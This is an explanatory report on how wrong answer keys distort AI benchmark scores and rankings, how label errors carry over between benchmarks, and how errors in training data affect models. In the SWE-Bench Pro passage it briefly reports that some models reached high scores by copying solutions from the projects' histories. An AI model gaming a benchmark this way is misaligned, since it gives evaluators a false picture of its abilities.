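Wrong labels can distort a research finding as well as a score. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated a study of how often AI reviewers reject correct programs. Some of the programs came from the MBPP benchmark, and the released test code for it defined its checks but never ran them. As a result, some programs labelled correct contained bugs, and a model that found one was scored as raising a false alarm.

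When asked to explain and fix any fault, six models rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original scoring labelled correct. They rejected 5.9% of those labelled correct after Farrag checked the labels against the written requirements. Later tests exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the first round of checking.

A benchmark score can matter even when nobody is comparing models. OpenAI uses benchmark results to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If a faulty answer key lowers a model's score, the company could underestimate what the model can do.

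### When rankings change

Wrong answer keys lower every model's score, but they change the ranking only if they affect some models more than others. Suppose two strong models take a benchmark of 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 questions with sound keys | 86 | 84 |
| Right answers to the 10 questions with wrong keys | 9 | 5 |
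| Wrong answers that match the wrong keys | 0 | 4 |
| Questions truly answered correctly | 95 | 89 |
| Published score | 86% | 88% |

Model A is better by six questions, but Model B scores two points higher because it makes four of the same mistakes as the question writers. Ten wrong answer keys out of 100 can shift the gap between two models by at most ten points. They therefore cannot reverse a lead of more than ten on the questions with correct keys, but models near the top of a ranking are often much closer than that.

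If neither of two models matches any of the wrong answer keys, their ranking depends only on the questions with correct keys. This is probably why FrontierMath's rankings stayed similar even though Epoch had to deal with 42% of its problems. A model that makes a mistake is very unlikely to get the same large wrong number as the problem's writer.

A model can match a wrong key by accident much more easily in a multiple-choice exam. On four-option questions with a wrong key, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, while a perfect model scores zero. Such questions narrow the gap between weak and strong models but seldom reverse it unless the models are already close or there are many errors.

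The seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam kept their order on the full set, apart from two that had been tied. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first.

The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, one of the seven models. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full set, but four of the other six models gained more, so there is no sign in these results that the revision favoured it.

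Models are more likely to match a wrong answer key when they have learned from the same sources as the people who wrote it. FutureHouse suspects that the wrong answer about ampules came from a misleading slide on a Californian government website, and notes that AI search tools find the same slide and give the same answer. A tool that repeats the slide therefore scores higher on that question than one that correctly follows the standard.

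Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition. On mislabelled ImageNet images, larger models were better than smaller ones at predicting the original wrong labels and worse at predicting the corrected ones. They had learned systematic mistakes that the training and test images shared. Correcting the test labels did not change the ranking, because the errors were too few to outweigh the larger models' advantage on the other images. But if the share of mislabelled images had been 6 percentage points higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original ones.

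Jin and colleagues, cited by Farrag, found that annotation errors also distort scores and rankings in benchmarks that test how well models turn questions into database queries.

Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their tasks and solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Based on OpenAI's counts, the highest possible score would be between 75% and 77% if all the broken tasks were impossible except those with lenient tests. Some models must therefore have passed tests that reject most correct repairs, by guessing the required details or knowing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'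 histories.

OpenAI observed the effect of such knowledge in its own model, GPT-5.2. One task in SWE-bench Verified can be passed only by adding a setting called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. While working on it, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit.

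## Are wrong benchmark answers copied into later benchmarks and into training?

Some wrong answers are copied into later benchmarks, because labelling by hand is expensive and developers often build a new benchmark from the questions and answers of an old one. Researchers have traced individual faults from one benchmark to the next. But many faults in derived benchmarks are new, because converting old questions to a new format can introduce errors. There is less evidence about training, although one controlled experiment found that wrong benchmark labels made a model less accurate.

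### Finding wrong answers from the pattern of responses

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks totalling 20,986 items. Three have factual or mathematical questions: GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH. The other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test whether a model can pick the best of several responses, as reward models and AI judges must. Their answer keys record which response the creators marked as best.

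The researchers ran 114 models on these items and fitted a curve to the results for each item. The method comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. The chance that a model matches the key is:

chance = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for instance by guessing. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that a very strong model matches it. A sound item should have a ceiling close to 1.

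One RM-Bench item asks for a JavaScript function that returns the counts of even and odd palindromes. The response marked as better ends by returning "(evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript gives only the second count. The response marked as worse returns both. A strong model is likely to detect the bug and choose the other response, so strong models are marked wrong on this item more often than weak ones, which may miss the difference and choose almost at random.

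To detect this pattern, Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. For an item with two options, the chances of matching the key might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 52% | 48% |
| Average model | 75% | 25% |
| Strong model | 98% | 2% |

The test flags an item if the responses fit the second curve better. It flagged 874 of the 19,164 items that the researchers could fit. A hard item with a correct key usually passes, because the few models that solve it are the strongest.

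Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear best answer had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But these percentages depend on the verdicts of an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which read the arguments that other strong models had given for each side. If strong models share a misconception, the test will flag a correct label and the judge may well agree that it is wrong. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes endorsed the label when both responses were acceptable.

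Much of the test's power comes from how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key. Ranking the items by that alone gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, only slightly below the test's 95%. Both methods can fail when strong models agree on a tempting wrong answer. The test flagged six of 165 GPQA items, which the researchers had assumed to be sound because experts wrote them and only specialists could reliably check them. Responses alone can't show whether the key is right in such cases, so the test produces a list for people to review rather than corrections.

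### Errors that came from an older benchmark

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150 because the stored solution in effect uses one apple a day for Nancy. Another team later turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, keeping the stored answers and taking the wrong options from mistakes made by 60 open models. For this problem, 240 is not among the options, so a model that solves it correctly cannot select its answer.

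A longer chain begins with SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems. One problem is to calculate how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path after being dropped from a height of 180 metres. The answer given in SciBench, 209.1 metres, is correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes a version of the problem with ten options. Its answer key lists 198.7 metres as correct, although 209.1 is also an option.

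JudgeBench then copied the question and its wrong answer key from MMLU-Pro. It shows a model two responses, one giving 198.7 metres and the other 202.7. Both are wrong, but the model is marked correct only if it picks the first. One round of copying introduced the error and the next carried it over, as in the earlier calculation of how errors build up in a sequence database.

Benchmarks can also inherit faults from the tests used to check their answers. RM-Bench's creators used tests from HumanEvalPack, an older coding collection, to decide which of two programs was correct. Land and Bikel found that these tests sometimes miss a bug, so the faulty program is labelled as the better response. They found the same problem in RewardBench, which also uses HumanEvalPack. The code-review benchmarks that Farrag re-examined draw on HumanEvalPack and three other collections.

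One error can become several within a single benchmark. RM-Bench's creators wrote each response in three styles and combined the versions into as many as nine items per pair. A wrong label on the original pair carries over to all of them. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items, so there must be fewer than 874 independent mistakes.

### Errors that arise during copying

The team that converted GSM8K to multiple choice also converted MATH, a collection of harder problems. In the GSM8K version, the three items that Land and Bikel judged faulty on close review had all inherited their faults from the original. In the MATH version, the 16 items they judged faulty all had a fault introduced by the conversion, because two of the options expressed the same answer in different notation.

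An answer key can also become doubtful when the answer options change. One MMLU question asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. The key is apoptosis, in which the cell destroys itself, and it was the best of the four original options. MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write more options, including one in which the cell bursts as the virus multiplies. Textbooks support that answer equally well, but the key is still only apoptosis. JudgeBench later reused this question too.

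Translation creates similar problems. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, a set of the first 250 GSM8K test problems translated into several languages, with their original answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes in the human translations. In one problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version says "each additional glass". Four glasses would cost $16 in English and $14 in German, but both versions have the same stored answer.

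Land and Bikel found that, across the seven benchmarks, errors introduced during construction were more common than inherited ones. Many came from the way RM-Bench pairs short versions of good responses with long versions of flawed ones, to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. Shortening made some of the good responses useless. In one pair, the task is to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common, but the "better" response only restates the task in a sentence, while the "worse" one contains a working program.

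Selecting items for a benchmark can raise the share of errors even if nobody changes the items, and the filter for Humanity's Last Exam probably did this. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same effect in image benchmarks built from pictures that models got wrong.

ImageNet is the best-known source of derived image benchmarks. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its test images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the minimum that Northcutt and colleagues had reported. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

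Some later test sets reuse ImageNet's pictures and labels, so they repeat individual mistakes like this one. Others use new photographs, which avoids those mistakes, but keep ImageNet's list of categories, including ones that overlap or have misleading names.

### Rules and worked steps

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. Two of them, LegalBench and DeonticBench, took tax questions from an older dataset, SARA, and the two introduced different faults.

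One LegalBench item asks whether a woman with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056 in tax. The copied answer, yes, is correct under the full statute, but LegalBench's excerpt leaves out the tax rates, so a model can't derive the answer from the text it receives.

DeonticBench kept SARA's statutes and answers unchanged and added programs meant to derive each answer. Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 14 of the 376 programs for these questions. One program counts a taxpayer's dependent father twice and forgets the taxpayer's own exemption, so the two mistakes cancel out and the final answer passes the check. DeonticBench released the programs for training as well as analysis, and training a model on this one would teach it both mistakes.

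A revised benchmark can inherit errors from its earlier version. PolicyGuardBench has a later, stricter edition whose training and test portions no longer share any of the recorded web sessions on which the questions are based. This edition moved records between the two portions but kept every label. Both editions contain 279 groups of identical questions with contradictory labels, and the number of such groups within the test portion rose from 22 to 60.

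Xiao and Cai also tested what happens when a benchmark gives models its own wrong answers as solved steps. In OpenExempt, models work out how much of a bankrupt person's property the law protects from creditors. The program that computes the answers for one task applies each exemption only once, even where the benchmark's notes allow a married couple to claim it twice. For one car worth $8,200, it gives a maximum protected value of $4,450, although the final answer in a later task protects the whole car. Prompts for the later tasks present the $4,450 figure as already established.

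The researchers took 69 of these cases, added assumptions about ownership and eligibility so that each had one answer, and asked three models how much property would remain unprotected. The table shows how many of the models' answers the researchers accepted.

| Model | Original steps supplied | Corrected steps supplied | No steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
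| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Only Haiku improved substantially with the corrected steps, and all three models did best when given no steps. Each model answered each version only once, so differences of one or two cases mean little. But Haiku's large improvement suggests that a copied error in an intermediate step can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right.

### A reward model that matched the wrong labels

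A model that gives correct answers may have learned them from the benchmark or worked them out. Giving the same wrong answers as the benchmark is better evidence that the model learned from it, much as a shared misspelling is better evidence of copying between protein records than a shared correct word.

Land and Bikel took the labels their test had flagged and compared how often six reward models agreed with them. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. No similar gap appeared on the factual benchmarks.

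The researchers leave two explanations open. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which may have included benchmark items or their sources by accident. Or the developers may have fitted the model too closely to the benchmarks without training on the items, for example by using synthetic data shaped by earlier benchmark releases or by choosing the version with the best scores. The developers have not released the training data, so outsiders can't search it for the flagged items.

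The model may also have learned the same rule of thumb that produced the labels. For example, if it had learned to prefer short responses, it would agree with many of RM-Bench's faulty labels without having seen them. The 78% figure is a reason to inspect the training data, but it does not prove that anyone copied the benchmark.

### Training on wrong medical scores

In one experiment with MedCalc-Bench, researchers know exactly which labels were used in training. In this benchmark, models read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score. AI produced much of the answer key. GPT-3.5 matched patients with scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and scripts did the arithmetic. One patient's score requires an albumin value, which the notes don't give. GPT-4 apparently used the patient's haemoglobin value, 17.1, instead, and the answer key lists the score as −2.75.

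Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test labels five times. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five checks rejected the label. They then had the same model calculate the scores without seeing the labels, and 286 labels (27.3%) looked wrong or impossible to calculate. The two results agree closely, but the model could have made the same mistakes both times.

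Three physicians therefore worked out 50 of the disputed scores. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the original ones in 10. The new labels were clearly better, but they still differed from the physicians' answers in about a quarter of these difficult cases.

The team next trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. Both were trained on the same 4,593 questions from the benchmark's training portion. The program rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching labels that the team had recalculated with Gemini.

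On the 50 questions with physicians' answers, the untrained model scored 28%. Training on the original, flawed labels still raised this to 38.4%, but training on the new ones raised it to 51.9%. The gap of 13.5 percentage points between the two exaggerates the usual effect, because the team chose these 50 questions from those on which the two sets of labels disagreed most.

On 887 test questions, the first model scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. The recalculated labels were also the answer key, so the second model could have gained points by reproducing Gemini's mistakes. Across three other medical test sets, including two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, it led by only about one point. For this one small model, then, the effect was large on the task with wrong labels and small elsewhere.

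### How the chains compare with those in biology

The chains of copied errors found so far in AI are short. The hawk problem was copied twice, from SciBench to MMLU-Pro and then to JudgeBench. A chain in GenBank can continue for as long as biologists add records. But a biologist usually copies a label to one sequence or a small batch, while the creator of a derived benchmark may copy thousands of answers at once.

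AI researchers often have a better record of where a label came from than sequence databases, which often don't store which entry supplied it. MGSM's creators state which GSM8K problems they used, and MMLU-Pro's question numbers helped Land and Bikel trace the hawk problem. *SoK* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for classifying encrypted internet traffic, recommends recording where each label came from and rechecking inherited labels whenever the task changes. But researchers can't trace a label any further if a company doesn't publish its training data, as with the Skywork model.

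In both fields, corrections do not automatically reach existing copies. A biologist who searches GenBank at least sees the current version of each record, but an AI developer can keep using an old file for years. MedCalc-Bench's creators began releasing corrected versions in November 2025. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published in January 2026, they came much closer with the original version than with a corrected one. Most researchers also still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, although several teams have published corrections.

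Developers have a reason to keep the old labels because changing an answer key makes new scores hard to compare with published ones. Ye and colleagues themselves used the original MedCalc-Bench partly for this reason. For ImageNet, the corrected sets of labels also differ from one another, so there is no obvious replacement for the original.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the errors in derived benchmarks is inherited. Xiao and Cai confirmed that other researchers had used several of the nine benchmarks. They often could not tell whether those researchers had used the faulty tasks or versions, so they did not attribute any change in published scores to the faults. Several teams trained models on MedCalc-Bench's original labels before the corrections appeared, but how much accuracy those models lost is unknown.

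## What do errors in training data do to AI models?

Errors in training data tend to do little damage when they differ from one another, because the correct examples outnumber each particular mistake. The same mistake repeated many times is more harmful, since a model can learn it just as it learns true patterns. Researchers have counted errors in training data far more often than they have measured their effects.

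### What can be wrong when there are no labels?

Most of a pretraining corpus has no labelled answers, so "mislabelled" needs a broader meaning. A web page may state that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The corpus may also record the wrong language, source or licence for the page. An image's caption may describe something that isn't in the image.

A model learns to reproduce false statements and captions in its training data. Developers use language tags to choose training text, so wrong tags can fill a model's "Hawaiian" data with another language, even though the model usually doesn't learn to reproduce the tags themselves. A wrong licence record can expose the model's developer to a lawsuit, though it doesn't make the model less accurate.

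### Text in the wrong language

Developers build multilingual corpora by running a language-identification program on huge numbers of web pages. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections. They found no correct lines in 15 of the collections, and less than half of the sample was usable in 87.

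Some of the mistakes resemble those BLAST makes when the right species is missing from the database. In mC4, a large web corpus, much of the text tagged as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was in Kinyarwanda, spoken mainly in Rwanda. Much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana. The language-identification program did not cover the true languages, so it tagged the text as languages that looked similar.

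A random sample of the whole mC4 corpus would hardly reveal the errors in smaller languages. On average, 16% of lines were in the wrong language when the team weighted every language equally, but only 2.3% when it weighted languages by size. This is because English and a few other large languages, which had almost no errors, make up most of the corpus.

Recent audits have found similar problems in data for small languages. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked 100 random items from each of several collections in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. NLLB supposedly contains 8.7 million Lombard sentences with English translations, but 99% of the sample was unusable. In HPLT 3.0, a recent web corpus, only 12% of the sample was correct, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. According to *MameLoshnLM*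 (2026), 42.2% of the documents in mC4's Yiddish section are genuine, high-quality Yiddish.

*HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports a more favourable result for its own corpus. Fluent speakers inspected documents in 23 languages and found few wrong language tags, except that the "Bosnian" was mostly Serbian and the "Asturian" often Spanish. The two results are compatible because the developers could check only languages for which they had found speakers, and these are less likely to be the small languages where tags are least accurate.

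A correct language tag doesn't guarantee useful text. In another web corpus, CulturaX, 93% of the Lombard sample was boilerplate, almost all of it from bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and transport stops. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent to search 26.5 million Slovak documents in the corpus FineWeb2. The agent's rules for finding Czech or mixed text matched less than 0.3% of the documents, although they may have missed some. But one network of machine-written spam sites supplied 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. A native speaker judged 14 of 19 documents sampled from these sites defective.

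Kreutzer and colleagues also looked for signs that bad text harms models. They compared translation quality across 21 languages in a model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar data. Quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was highest (0.73) with the estimated number of correct sentences, which combines the two. Languages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the errors caused the poor translations.

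Stricter filtering can remove good text along with bad. Applying a better language-identification program to the worst collections raised the median share of correct text from 14% to 44%, but it also discarded more than three quarters of the correct sentences. If a language has little text, a developer may do better to keep the errors than to lose that much correct text.

### False statements, captions and licences

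Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to look for statements in the English edition that contradict other parts of it. The system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the 700. For example, one table dates the dukedom of Châtellerault to 1492, the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born, but he received the title in 1515.

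Like the 2006 comparison of fungal sequences, this method finds only errors that another entry contradicts, so 3.3% is not the share of Wikipedia's statements that are false.

Sentences paired as translations can also differ in meaning. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true when written, but a model trained on the pair could learn to replace one country's leader with another's.

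Developers of image generators often train them on captions written by AI. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, compared their own AI-written captions with four older sets for the same images. Two AI judges checked each claim in the first 64 words of a caption against the picture. They rejected a smaller share of the claims in the new captions, by 5 to 16 percentage points, so a judge must have rejected about 16% or more of the claims in at least one older set. One judge belongs to the same model family as the new captioner and might share its mistakes, but the judge from a different family also rejected a smaller share of the claims in the new captions.

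AI captioners also repeat the same patterns across millions of images. In a sample from PixelProse, an older dataset, every caption opened with a stock phrase such as "The image shows". The phrase isn't false, but people rarely begin a request for a picture that way.

Licence records are often missing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found that three popular hosting sites left the licence unspecified for about 70% of the datasets it reviewed. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

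Unlike wrong species names, which spread when people copy labels, licence terms tend to disappear because people don't copy them. Among chains that began with a "share-alike" dataset, which requires adapted versions to keep the same terms, only 4.7% still had such a licence at the end. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that even among datasets labelled with common permissive licences, 96.5% did not include the licence text that those licences require.

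The Books3 dataset circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but the licence had no basis because the dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In a case against Anthropic over pirated books, a US court later ruled that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

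### Random and repeated errors

An error rate alone doesn't show how much harm wrong labels will do. Suppose a program is learning to sort mushroom photographs into ten species, and 60% of the photographs of one species are mislabelled. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine species, each appears on about 7% of the photographs, and the correct label is still the most common at 40%. If the wrong labels all name the same look-alike, that name is more common than the correct one.

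| Label on the photographs | Errors scattered evenly | Errors all name one look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| True species | 40% | 40% |
| The look-alike | 6.7% | 60% |
| Each of the other eight species | 6.7% | 0% |

Training pushes a model's predictions towards the labels on similar examples. When errors are scattered across different labels, the true species is still six times as common as any other label, so the model's best guess is right, although its confidence may be too low. When errors repeat the same wrong label, the model learns to predict the look-alike.

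If there are *k* classes and the errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, the true label stays the most common as long as the error rate is below (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors fall in one wrong class, the limit is 50%.

These limits apply only when there are plenty of examples. With only five photographs of the species, the chance that none is labelled correctly is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A large model may also memorise individual examples, including mislabelled ones.

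Fungal misidentification is usually closer to the second case, because people confuse a species with particular look-alikes and copy one another's names. A model trained on GenBank's *Xylodon flaviporus* sequences, most of which share one invalid name, would learn that name. Swapped samples and stray spores produce more scattered errors, which affect a model less if there are enough correct records.

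Repeated errors also occur in AI datasets. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents from litigation, which people without specialist training later sorted into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains that a model trained on labels with widespread, consistent errors learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it. The larger ImageNet models that reproduced the test set's wrong labels had learned repeated errors this way.

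### Cleaning a set of human preferences

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two AI answers. Some of the choices are hard to defend. In one conversation, a person who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The rater chose the answer that suggests trying to drive as a test, rather than the one that recommends a bus or an Uber.

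In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors and measured the effect of removing them. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found 15 similar conversations. They then measured how much a model's prediction for the original pair changed when the model was given one of these conversations with the rater's choice. They took the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual results and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini flagged 3,873 training pairs as flawed. The same procedure found 191 errors among the 8,552 test pairs.

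The team then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four versions of the data. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer labelled as better in the test data.

| Training data | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Flawed pairs deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Flawed pairs reversed, or deleted if neither choice could be trusted | 68.96% | 69.77% |
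| Nearly all 8,500 unusual pairs deleted, without asking Gemini | 68.79% | 69.71% |

Repairing the training data raised the score by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, while repairing only the test labels raised it by 0.7 without any change to the model. A developer who saw only the scores before and after both repairs, 68.45% and 69.77%, might credit the whole gain to better training, although more than half of it came from repairing the test labels.

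The training effect is also uncertain. A second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original test, only 0.1 points above the run on uncleaned data. The team therefore took one partly trained model and finished its training five times on each version of the data. On the 142 test pairs whose labels the team had reversed, the models finished on repaired data averaged 71.9% and those finished on the original data averaged 68.3%. The difference was consistent, with every run on repaired data beating every run on the original, but it amounts to about five pairs. On the whole repaired test, the difference was 0.15 points.

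The gain was small partly because the team changed only about 2.4% of the training pairs. Gemini judged 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs to be at fault when it compared them with a contradicting neighbour. If those judgements are right, the full dataset contains roughly 24,000 flawed pairs, and most of them were still in the "cleaned" versions.

Another reason is that the model had learned little from the errors. After training on the original data, it matched the recorded choice for 71% of a sample of clean pairs but only 41% of the flawed ones. The many similar pairs with sensible labels had outweighed the flawed ones, as the correct photographs outweigh scattered errors in the mushroom example.

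The search works less well for mistakes that most raters make, because it depends on pairs that contradict each other. In another dataset, HelpSteer2, one rater gave full marks to an answer that listed unverifiable sources, while another marked down a similar answer. Song and colleagues could find the mistake only because the second rater had noticed the problem.

No humans rechecked the HH-RLHF labels. When the team asked two other AI models about the test errors, all three models agreed on only 38 of them, and at least two agreed on 118. The trained model and the AI judges may also share preferences that differ from those of human raters.

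### How a nonsense phrase got into language models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Software that digitised the scanned pages read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

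The phrase appeared again in the English text of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues suspect a translation error, since scanning electron microscopy is a common technique and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

The old scans may have had nothing to do with the later papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the scanning explanation began as a guess by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers. The translation error could explain the Iranian papers on its own. In one later paper, the publisher MDPI corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which also fits a mistranslation.

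Snoswell and colleagues tested when language models picked up the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. In a test of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error also appeared in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared the models' known training data and identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

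Few known papers contained the phrase when GPT-3 came out in 2020, although nobody knows how many copies were in its training data. The case suggests that a false phrase can be extremely rare in a corpus and still be what a model predicts in a particular context, because the corpus contains hardly any other text that fits there. Similarly, a false sentence about an obscure species may affect a model more than one about a famous mushroom, because there may be no true sentences about the obscure species to outweigh it.

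The test used passages from the papers themselves, which made the error as easy as possible to trigger, so it doesn't show how often the models would use the phrase in ordinary writing. It also covers only one phrase, which people noticed because it was so odd. A wrong date or a plausible but false species name would be much harder to spot.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. AI writing tools may have supplied it to some authors, while others may have copied it or made the same translation error. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in a 2024 paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria, and later issued a correction. Any such paper on the open web can enter the next training corpus, where models as well as people may have written the phrase.

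### Models trained on model output

The Slovak spam sites show how quickly machine-written text can enter training data. They were almost absent from the corpus before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one web crawl in 2023.

When developers train each new model on text from the previous one, the models gradually lose information about the original human writing. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. A limited sample of text leaves out some of what the previous model could produce, a model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and training may not find the best possible version of the model.

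The limited sample alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose 1% of the original texts mention a rare mushroom, and a model that has learned this share perfectly generates 100 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mention the mushroom is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about it, and neither does any later model trained only on the successor's output.

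*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this process as a random walk, in which chance errors move each generation a little further from the original data. Errors that lean in one direction speed up the process. In the most extreme outcome, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines as total collapse, the model's output converges on a single token (a word or part of a word).

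Model collapse is most severe when each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that people don't usually throw away the original data. In its experiments, keeping the real data and adding each generation's output to it prevented collapse.

A simplified calculation shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose the first generation estimates an average, such as the mean cap width of a mushroom species, from a batch of real measurements. Each later generation gets a new batch of the same size, which the previous generation made up around its own estimate. It then makes a new estimate from either that batch alone or all the batches so far. The table gives the expected squared error, with the first generation's error set to 1.

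| Generation | New batch alone | All batches kept | The same number of batches, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

If each generation trains on only the new batch, its error adds to all the earlier ones. If it trains on every batch so far, each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the last, and the error after *n* generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds 1.65.

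The last column shows that more real data would have reduced the error a hundredfold. The 99 batches of generated data instead made the estimate slightly worse than it was with the first real batch alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained only on real data.

Researchers still disagree about whether keeping the original data solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study that found collapse even with a mixture of real and generated data, and another that argues that accumulating data only delays collapse. The paper suggests that developers may need to add fresh real data in every generation. In the mushroom example, new texts written by people would give later models another chance to learn about the lost species.

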